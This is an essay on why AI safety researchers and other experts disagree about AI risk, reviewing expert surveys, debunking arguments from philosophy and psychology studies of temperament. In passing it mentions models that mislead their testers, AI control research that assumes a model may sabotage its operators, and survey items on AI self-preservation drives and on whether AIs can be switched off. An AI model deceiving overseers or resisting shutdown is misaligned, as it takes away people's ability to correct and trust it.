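# How temperament, training and career incentives shape which AI safety agendas researchers find plausible

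## How a researcher's background could shape their view of AI safety

AI safety research aims to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The people who do it and the machine-learning researchers who follow it from outside the field disagree about how dangerous AI is and which work would help, often after reading the same papers.

Mara and Joel are two invented researchers. Mara came to AI safety through a fellowship for students worried about advanced AI, and now studies the inner workings of language models at an AI company. Joel trained partly in sociology and works at a university, where he audits hiring software for discrimination. They know each other's literature, and both accept that current models sometimes mislead the people testing them and that hiring software sometimes treats applicants unfairly. Mara thinks the misleading models matter far more for what to do next, while Joel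 thinks the unfair software does, and neither knows a fact that would change the other's mind. Their backgrounds may explain why they disagree, but several quite different processes would produce the same pattern.

Real disagreements can be much wider. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) starts from the views of two AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

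### Safety agendas and risk estimates

A safety agenda is a line of research that aims to reduce harm from AI. The consultancy Arb Research, in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, sorted a year of technical papers and posts into about 70 of them. What makes something an agenda, according to the review's *Methodology* page, is "similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The main ones, with two from outside the review's scope at the end, are these:

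- Interpretability researchers take a model's network apart and work out what its components compute.
- Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for instance whether it could help someone build a weapon or would deceive its supervisors.
- Iterative alignment nudges a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. Most AI companies have teams for this, and Arb Research guesses at more than 500 full-time staff.
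- AI control starts from the assumption that a model may be working against its operators, and looks for ways to get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage.
- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise a model on tasks whose results people cannot easily check, for example by having models debate each other.
- Alignment theory seeks a mathematical and philosophical account of things like agency and goals, in the hope that it will hold for systems far more capable than today's.
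- Governance research studies the laws, standards and institutions that affect how companies build and release AI.
- Fairness research looks for bias and discrimination in models and tries to reduce them.

Even a list like this depends on who draws it up. Arb Research left out policy and misuse. The *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, puts fairness among topics "less associated with 'safety'", and its author says it probably leans towards the areas they know best. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, had contributions from dozens of researchers at universities and AI developers, along with people from governments and civil society. It opens with risk assessment and then covers building trustworthy systems. Its drafters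 revised it over several rounds to bring out points of broad agreement, so it shows which topics most contributors would keep on the list but little about how any of them would rank those topics.

Many agendas rest on assumptions about how dangerous AI models are. Steering, one of the smaller agendas, means adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. Its entry on the website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists the assumptions behind it, including that language models "don't seem very dangerous" and that deception is hard for them. AI control assumes nearly the opposite. A person who expects models to deceive therefore has a logical reason to prefer control to steering, and temperament or salary isn't needed to explain the preference. But beliefs about danger don't explain every preference. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) mostly described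 a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, while some worried more about inequality and collapsing institutions. Their favourite research directions were interpretability, evaluations and governance, and either concern could lead a person to any of these.

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a stated harm from AI by a stated date. When the harm is human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, the estimate is informally called P(doom). The harm and the date matter as much as the number, because the same person can consistently give 5% to human extinction by 2050 and 30% to an AI disaster that kills a million people by 2100. Two people who each give one of these figures may therefore not disagree.

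These numbers are also hard to check. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of thousands of houses, but no such record exists for the larger AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, cites this lack of base rates as one reason why estimates about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power are so difficult to calibrate. (A forecaster is calibrated if about one in ten of the things they call 10% likely happen.) The study also found disagreement that no data would settle. For example, whether the firms that supply computing infrastructure should answer for harm that arises from interactions among many AI agents depends largely on how a person thinks about blame. Mara and Joel could also disagree in this way, over whose suffering comes first and how much the distant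 future counts.

### Five explanations for a link between background and view

If a survey finds that people who work on AI safety give higher risk estimates than other machine-learning researchers, the difference could have at least five causes, all of which can operate at once.

One explanation is selection, in which people who already hold a view choose a field or employer that suits it, or the employer chooses them. Mara may have been worried at nineteen and looked for a job to match. Testing this would require asking students for their estimates before they specialise, then recording which fields and employers they end up in. If the future safety researchers already differ from the other students by as much as working safety researchers differ from their peers, selection is enough to explain the gap.

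Training in a discipline's methods and examples may also change what a researcher finds plausible. A student who spends years on case studies of harm to real people, for instance, may come to find forecasts about future systems unconvincing. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of safety and ethics researchers, describes their ratings of research methods as "filtered through the lens of their epistemic training". But students who like talking to people may choose disciplines that use interviews, so selection could explain the differences between disciplines just as well. Showing a training effect requires assessing the same people before and after training and comparing them with similar people who did not receive it. One of the cleanest tests would be for a fellowship with more good applicants than places to choose among them by lottery, then compare winners with losers a few years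 later.

Career incentives include pay, funding, publication and status. They can change what researchers study, what they conclude, or only what they say publicly, and each effect needs its own test. A difference between anonymous and signed answers would suggest that researchers are holding back their views. Following researchers as they move between employers could show whether their conclusions change with their employer, but the study would need to check whether their views changed before or after the move, because people also leave jobs after changing their minds.

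Researchers may also disagree because one group knows more than the other. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, and takes this as a sign that the gap in knowledge affects how they judge the risk. It is equally possible that people who are already worried read more about AI safety. A sceptic would add that familiarity with a community's vocabulary doesn't prove that its claims are true. A better test would use questions that both camps accept as fair, or give the missing material to a random half of the participants and see whether their estimates change. Knowledge is especially hard to separate from incentives among employees of AI companies, who may have seen unreleased models and may also own shares.

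The last explanation is that a survey's results depend on who answers it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, while in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. Those polls clearly went to different populations at different times, but the effect of who answers is harder to see when a survey goes to everyone in a field and the people who care about the subject are the ones who reply. Surveyors can check for this by following up with people who did not answer, or by paying for replies and watching whether the average changes as more come in.

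### How sorting alone can produce a gap

An example with invented numbers shows how much effect selection and uneven response can have by themselves. Of 1,000 machine-learning researchers, 200 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other 800 put it at 2%, so the average estimate is 5.6%.

Now suppose 10% of the worried group (20 people) and 1% of the unworried group (8 people) go into safety work. The 28 safety researchers have an average estimate of (20 × 20% + 8 × 2%) ÷ 28, or 14.9%. The 972 who stay outside average 5.3%. An observer who saw only these two averages might conclude that safety work raises a person's estimate by nearly ten percentage points, even though nobody in the example has changed their mind. Training could produce the same averages if all 1,000 people started at an average of 5.3% and safety work raised the average of 28 of them to 14.9%. An observer with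 only a single survey taken at the end could not tell which had happened.

If surveyors contact all 1,000 researchers, and 30% of the worried group and 10% of the unworried group respond, they will get 60 answers of 20% and 80 answers of 2%. The published average will be 9.7%, well above the true average of 5.6%. If the surveyors knew the two response rates, they could correct the average by giving each unworried answer three times the weight of a worried one. They don't know the rates because they have no record of what the people who didn't respond think. They can weight by things they do know, such as country or seniority, but this helps only to the extent that those things correlate with opinion. The published average could also be too low, if worried researchers were less likely to respond.

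A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is no straight-line relation between them. Among the 1,000 researchers in the example, the correlation between working in safety and giving a high estimate is about 0.22. Squaring it gives the share of the variance, or spread, in the estimates that is explained by whether someone works in safety, which here is about 5%. This share is small even though the two groups' averages are 14.9% and 5.3%, because safety researchers are few and 180 of the 200 worried people work somewhere else. A large gap between two groups is therefore compatible with a background factor that explains very little of the disagreement in the field as a whole.

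"Explained" is an arithmetic term here and does not imply causation. The usual obstacle to a causal reading is confounding, in which a third factor influences both of the correlated quantities. In the example, that factor is people's prior opinion, which led some of them into safety work and also determined the estimate they give now. Among people who began at 20%, the gap between safety researchers and outsiders disappears. Statisticians call this kind of comparison adjusting for the confounder. It works only if the confounder was measured, and a one-off survey does not measure what its respondents believed before they entered the field.

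### Whether the cause of a belief should lower confidence in it

Suppose the evidence did show that Mara's training produced her view. It is a further question whether she should then hold it less firmly.

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether his education had shaped his own views. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers then relied heavily on the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. An analytic sentence is true by virtue of what its words mean; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example "Ophthalmologists are doctors". The truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "Ophthalmologists are rich", also depends on the facts. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, held that the distinction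 was a mistake. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely and decided that they failed. Later he noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly sided with Quine, and he could not believe this was an accident. It seemed that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no evidence that the distinction is sound.

He turned the worry into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

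1. It is irrational to believe one thing over its rival if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than the other side's.
3. In many cases people can see that they hold a belief, and not its rival, because of their upbringing or training, which gave them no better grounds than the other side has.
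4. So those beliefs are irrational.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it uses a belief's origin to question whether the belief is justified. Cohen was not sure this one is sound, as he found each premise hard to fault but the conclusion hard to accept. He also thought that someone raised to believe the earth is round need not worry that a different upbringing would have made them a flat-earther, because the grounds for a round earth are overwhelming and premise 3 does not apply.

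Cohen also considered whether knowing the case for your own side in more depth justifies keeping your belief. Mara has certainly seen a better case for interpretability than Joel has. But she has no reason to doubt that Joel has seen an equally good case for his audits, so her deeper knowledge gives her no advantage. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post on Cohen's example, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a belief is immediately in doubt if the other side's reasons are just as weighty when viewed impartially and each side merely knows its own reasons better.

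The philosopher Roger White was less impressed by this kind of challenge. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that a cause of a belief can also be a ground for it. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, and the memory both explains and supports the belief. White has two main replies to Cohen's puzzle, which Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, sets out in order to answer them. The first is that the history of a belief does not by itself undermine it. Cohen should be troubled that intelligent philosophers at Harvard disagree with him, but the story about graduate schools adds nothing to that. The second is that the challenge seems to require people to show that their reasoning is reliable without using any of it. Nobody can do this, so anyone who accepts the requirement ends up doubting everything.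 People must therefore sometimes be entitled to trust their reasoning without such proof.

Vavova thinks that a belief's history does matter, because it can be evidence of error even where nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, there would be no dissenters, but people who found out would still have cause for concern. Her main example is an experiment in which volunteers watch a video and then read data on whether pets help elderly patients. Afterwards the experimenters reveal that half the videos contained hidden cues that pushed viewers towards one reading of the data, but they will not say who saw which. A volunteer cannot reasonably reply, "Pets do help, and that is what I believe, so I must have been in the lucky half." There is a 50% chance that the cues distorted the volunteer's judgement, and the volunteer cannot use the belief in question to work out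 whether they did.

Vavova concludes from this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. This principle is weaker than the demand White objected to, because people do not have to prove themselves reliable first, and the mere possibility of error does not require them to revise a belief. Cohen, however, does have an independent reason. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, but their graduates held opposite beliefs, so one of the two had led its students into error, and it could as easily have been his. If he had known that Quine was magnetic and that Oxford's A. J. Ayer was a bore, he could have kept his view, because he could have suspected that charisma had swayed the Harvard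 students more.

This seems the better account of the AI case, mainly because it makes the answer depend on things people can find out. It also allows that training can improve judgement. A radiologist can see a tumour in a scan because of years of training, and that training is a good reason to believe the radiologist. But biopsies show whether radiologists are right, and nothing comparable exists for forecasts of an AI catastrophe. To claim that her training made her a better judge of the risk, Mara needs evidence from outside the dispute. A record of accurate forecasts of AI capabilities a year or two ahead would be some evidence, though skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones.

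People attribute their opponents' views to bias more readily than their own. One side can easily say that company researchers play down the danger because they own shares, and the other that safety researchers play it up because their friends do. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often such charges can justify someone in keeping a belief that others reject. They can do so only if the person making the charge has some reason, beyond the disagreement itself, to think the other side is more biased.

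What Mara should do therefore depends on which of the five explanations is true of her. If she was already worried at nineteen and chose her job accordingly, the job did not cause her belief, and she has to examine whatever worried her then. If the fellowship persuaded her, she is in Cohen's position and has to ask whether Joel's department was as good a place to learn about the subject as her fellowship. If her salary produced the belief, she has more reason to doubt it, because her employer's commercial interest is a poor guide to how dangerous its products are. If she has seen things in unreleased models that Joel has not, Joel should change his view, provided she is allowed to tell him what she saw. Uneven response to surveys affects what she should believe only if she took a survey's average as evidence. Several of these explanations are probably true at once, and she cannot tell by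 introspection how much each contributes.

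## What surveys of AI experts show about field, employer and risk estimates

Surveys can show whether people with different backgrounds give different answers about AI risk. Respondents to the main surveys had already chosen a field and an employer, so the results are better evidence that answers differ than evidence of why they differ.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field added about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. These fellows make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Of the respondents, 66% described themselves as academic researchers, 16% as industry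 engineers or researchers and 9% as AI safety researchers.

The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The averages for six of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
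| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers differ considerably from the other groups on the first three statements. But there were very few of them, probably seven, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. The industry averages are consistent with fourteen respondents.

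Academics and industry researchers in this sample barely differ in their views. The widest gap between them on any of the nine statements is 0.43 points, which could easily be chance with fourteen people on one side. A cynic might expect industry researchers to be more dismissive of safety work, but they most firmly rejected the idea that it wastes time. The large gap is between everyone else and a handful of people who mostly came through one safety fellowship, and selection could produce that gap without anyone changing their mind.

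Field concludes that experts cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is correlations between their answers. Those who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, that operators can always switch them off, and that AGI should come soon. Those who expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

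These correlations show that certain beliefs go together, but not that the experts form two camps. The same correlations would appear if opinion varied smoothly from one view to the other with most people near the middle, and several of the averages are close to 3. At least a fifth of respondents must also have held parts of both views, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

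### Whether unfamiliarity causes low concern

Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. In Field's detailed results, 21% of experts knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, although the abstract gives the figure as 21%.

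People less familiar with the idea tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity explains about 5% of the variation in answers. With roughly 90 to 110 answers, the true correlation could be anywhere from nearly zero to about −0.4. Percentages make the link between familiarity and opinion look stronger. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

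Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it, though low concern could equally be why people don't read it. The survey included a small experiment that partly tests this. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about technology: one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, was the baseline.

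If ignorance were the main cause of low concern, Russell's explanation should have raised readers' concern more than the WIRED article did. Answers drifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no significant effect of any text. This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only about 22 people per text completed this part, too few to detect anything but a large shift. Field interprets the lack of change as a sign of settled worldviews, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that sceptics mainly lack information.

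Two other results make the ignorance explanation less convincing. Given the 63% and 77% above, at least 40% of the sample must have been unfamiliar with instrumental convergence and still thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. And 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is much of what the term means, so many people knew the idea but not the term.

The seven safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. They know the terms from their work, and they rejected the claim that risks are overstated far more strongly than anyone else. If they scored two points above everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and the standard deviation across the whole sample was 1.4 points (both figures are guesses), they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's answers.

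The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning topics, such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. A sceptic could therefore argue that if unfamiliarity with safety terms explains why some people are calm, unfamiliarity with machine learning might explain why others are worried. Some unconcerned respondents also gave reasons that went beyond not knowing a term. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, since trends eventually level off, and another thought that neural networks could never produce AGI. The survey is at least as consistent with unconcerned people skipping the safety literature as with ignorance of it making them unconcerned.

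### Differences between fields in earlier and larger surveys

In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount that poll and report their own survey of four groups from 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked them to assume such machines would exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was an existential catastrophe.

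| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

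The groups largely agreed about the date and mostly agreed about which research approaches would contribute. The exception was whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, which 46% of the AGI conference-goers and none of the most-cited authors chose. But the AGI group thought catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did, and also thought an "extremely good" outcome more likely (28% against 20%).

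Müller and Bostrom describe this as a gap between theoretical and technical groups, but also note that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. So training in engineering rather than philosophy can't be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that people who already expected AI to transform the world were the ones who went to conferences about it.

The gap also affects the headline figure. The four groups together put the chance of a catastrophe at 18%, but 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the average to about 12%. Müller and Bostrom checked for bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Those three expected human-level machines sooner than the average for their groups, which is mildly reassuring, but the views of the other 25 are unknown. Hubert Dreyfus,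 a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased.

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, which ran them in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 20,000 people were invited, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven answered. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least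 a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, a range that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also cites.

Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that one part of the field dominated the results, but within every group, worried researchers may still have replied more often than calm ones. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, they could make up 40% of respondents but only about 18% of the field.

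Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 edition "should be out soon". The 2023 edition was still the usual benchmark in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 language models with those of the 1,321 researchers surveyed in that edition.

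### The Delphi study and the shortage of company researchers

Surveys of AI experts include few employees of the leading AI companies, which makes it hard to test whether an employer affects risk estimates. For example, the 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous responses. Between September and November 2025, 214 of them completed all three rounds. Of the 227 whose type of employer is known, 102 worked at universities and nine, or 4%, at frontier AI companies. Those nine are too few for a useful comparison, particularly since each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

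The panel consisted of people who worked on AI risk and had either two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers emailed people from a database and asked them to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people invited this way, 163 (20%) took part. The other 109, or two-fifths of the panel, volunteered through a public form or came through the organisers' professional networks. The organisers warn that the volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

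The experts on the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks, on average, at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. AI with dangerous capabilities got the highest estimate, at 21.5%. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than extinction.

People rated the risks they specialised in, but this did not always make a risk look worse than it would to an outsider. The people who claimed expertise in overreliance on AI rated its severity only 20th out of 24, while it came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The two questions differ, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that specialists always exaggerate their own subject.

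The experts tended to expect substantial harm from each risk. They disagreed most about catastrophe and gave it very different probabilities, especially for misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. These differences remained after two further rounds in which the experts saw one another's reasons, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments is unlikely to be the whole cause.

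### Which research experts prefer

Two people with the same risk estimate can still want different research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about research priorities directly in *Expert Survey*. They listed 105 technical research areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in those areas, to rate them. Of those invited, 53 (about 10%) rated at least one area. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance (how far solving its problems would reduce the risk of severe harm) and for tractability (how much progress $10 million would buy in two years). Multiplying the two averages gave a score out of 25.

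Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first with a score of 21.25, though only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Evaluations of whether models could help with weapons or would deceive people came next, followed by monitoring AI agents, which had nine ratings. The mathematical theory of deep learning ranked last. Respondents agreed most about evaluation and monitoring, and disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety can be proved. The twelve ratings of that agenda's importance had a standard deviation of 1.6 on a five-point scale, so some people must have rated it very low and others very high.

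Testing and applying interpretability methods was among the five areas on which researchers agreed most, while tracing the features and circuits inside a network had the second-widest disagreement. Asking researchers whether they favour "interpretability" in general would have hidden this difference.

The ranking omits all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because O'Brien and colleagues excluded any area that received two or fewer ratings on either question. They had contacted roughly equal numbers of specialists in each category, but the replies were much less balanced, and 84% of the respondents who described their expertise named machine learning or computer science. The definition of severe harm, which required more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, may have put some people off. Someone who audits hiring software, for example, might reasonably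 have concluded that the survey did not concern their work. Because so few people rated these areas, the ranking does not show whether experts consider fairness research promising.

Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues also could not check whether respondents gave their own specialities higher marks. Respondents rated areas they knew, so the ranking is best read as a record of how optimistic people are about the areas they know.

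### How "3% worry" and "most are concerned" can both be true

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. The team believes the survey is the largest of its kind. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that the team found "a very different story" from the warnings of human extinction. The 3% figure reached a wide audience through a *Nature* article of April 2026 on whether warnings of AI doom are realistic. Intelligibberish, in the web article *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), concludes that public discussion of the subject is "badly miscalibrated".

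That conclusion doesn't follow, because a researcher could give all three answers without changing her opinion. She might give human extinction a 5% chance and think AI is certain to flood the internet with disinformation. If asked what worries her most, she would write "disinformation" and join the 97%. If AI Impacts asked her for a probability, she would give the median answer. If Field asked whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, she would agree and join the 77%.

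The Delphi study shows a similar effect with real people, where limiting the number of concerns they could choose made each one look rare. Its experts gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but when they could choose only three main concerns, just 26.8% of them chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

In the London survey, few AI researchers put extinction at the top of their list when nobody had mentioned it. This is good evidence that the field isn't preoccupied with extinction, but poor evidence about how likely researchers think it is. AI Impacts' question has the opposite weakness, because it raises extinction with people who may never have thought about it and requires them to give a number.

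Even small changes in wording can affect experts' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when all human labour could be automated. Although the two events sound nearly identical, the first group forecast an even chance by 2047 and the second by 2116.

The choice of population can matter as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard, using a question about extinction adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2%. The organisers attribute the difference largely to who attends such events, along with changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*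 reports that in February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter complained that the summit's organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one another and had then presented the answers as the view of the field's leaders.

### The dispute over who runs the surveys

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Scientific American interviewed researchers who thought this funding had affected the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the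 questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume in some of them that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from FAccT and AIES, two leading conferences on AI and ethics.

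Grace replied that a complaint about her team being effective altruists is "probably hard to head off". She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. She thinks it matters whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Her team had also tried to address earlier criticism by inviting more people from more conferences.

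Mitchell's objection is the strongest, since leaving out those conferences must exclude many people who would put present harms first. Dietterich is right that an answer that assumes very capable machines is not evidence of whether they will exist. But the question that produced the 5% median contained no such assumption, and anyone who thought the danger imaginary could answer zero. It is harder to tell whether the funding influenced the questions. People who worry about extinction are likely to write surveys about it and to attract money from others who share the worry, so the questions might have been the same with a different funder.

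Who sends a survey may also affect who replies. Müller and Bostrom put their names on their questionnaire, and response rates were 65% and 49% in the two groups that had attended conferences they organised, compared with 29% and 10% in the other two groups. The names probably don't explain the whole difference, because conference-goers were likely more interested in the subject anyway.

The views of people sceptical of extinction warnings can shape their surveys too. O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to know whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" represented what researchers think, and they chose a question that lets any other worry displace extinction. Such choices strongly affect overall figures such as 3% or 5%. They have less effect on comparisons within a survey, such as Field's between safety researchers and academics, because everyone answered the same questions.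 To test the sponsor's influence directly, both sides could agree on the wording and then send the survey out under different organisations' names, chosen at random for each recipient.

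## Personality, cognitive traits and preferred theories

Two researchers with the same degree and employer can still differ in temperament, meaning their stable personality traits, cognitive style and values. One may enjoy a vaguely defined problem that irritates the other. If temperament affects which theories people accept, some disagreements about AI safety could persist no matter how much evidence researchers share. The best evidence on whether it does comes from psychology, which has enough researchers for a survey to detect small effects.

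### Sixteen disputes among psychologists

Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in psychologists’ cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, emailed a survey to 278,692 addresses taken from articles in psychology journals. About 3%, or 7,973 people, completed it. They rated their views on 16 disputed themes by moving a slider from 0 to 100 between two opposing statements. The themes included whether people are rational and self-interested, whether a computer is a useful analogy for the mind, and whether things like short-term memory really exist or are only theoretical constructs.

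Psychologists mostly agreed on some questions. Their average answer was 27.7 on whether people are rationally self-interested, and 74.1 on whether most behaviour can't be usefully studied without considering the social environment. They split into two groups on whether constructs like short-term memory are real, and on whether personality stays stable through life.

The respondents also filled in questionnaires that measured 14 traits, most of them about how people think. Spatial imagery, for example, is how easily someone can rotate a shape in their head, and cognitive structure is a need for logic and planning. Tolerance of ambiguity is the tendency to seek out and enjoy tasks with poor structure or no clear cues. Someone who loses interest in a problem that may have no solution would score low.

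Tolerance of ambiguity correlated with a wider range of themes than any other trait. Its strongest association was with the view of people as rationally self-interested, with a standardized coefficient of −0.181. Psychologists who were one standard deviation more tolerant of ambiguity rated their agreement with that view about 4.4 points lower, on average, on the 100-point slider. Because this calculation used only one trait, the coefficient equals the correlation, so tolerance of ambiguity explains 3.3% of the variance in that view.

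That was the largest association between any trait and any theme. The smallest association that Sulik and colleagues counted as statistically significant was 0.04, which explains less than 0.2% of the variance. They used a much stricter significance threshold than usual because they tested 224 trait-theme pairs.

The associations form a consistent pattern that random noise would be unlikely to produce. Psychologists who tolerated ambiguity were also less likely to think that constructs like short-term memory are real (−0.154) or that computers are a good analogy for the mind (−0.132), and more likely to prefer explanations that consider several mental processes together (0.122). Those with a strong need for structure tended toward the opposite views.

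Research methods were associated with larger differences in opinion. Psychologists who used brain imaging rated the importance of the social environment about half a standard deviation lower than those who did not. Scanners limit how many people can be studied together, but this practical limit does not require researchers to believe that social context matters less.

### Temperament among people who do the same research

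The figure of −0.181 is not adjusted for what people study. Psychologists who dislike ambiguity might choose subfields where everyone is taught to compare the mind to a computer, in which case their training could explain their views. To account for this, Sulik and colleagues calculated how similar the two people in each of about 24 million pairs of respondents were in their views on the 16 themes, their traits, their research areas, their methods and their topics. They then checked whether people with similar traits held more similar views than their research alone would predict.

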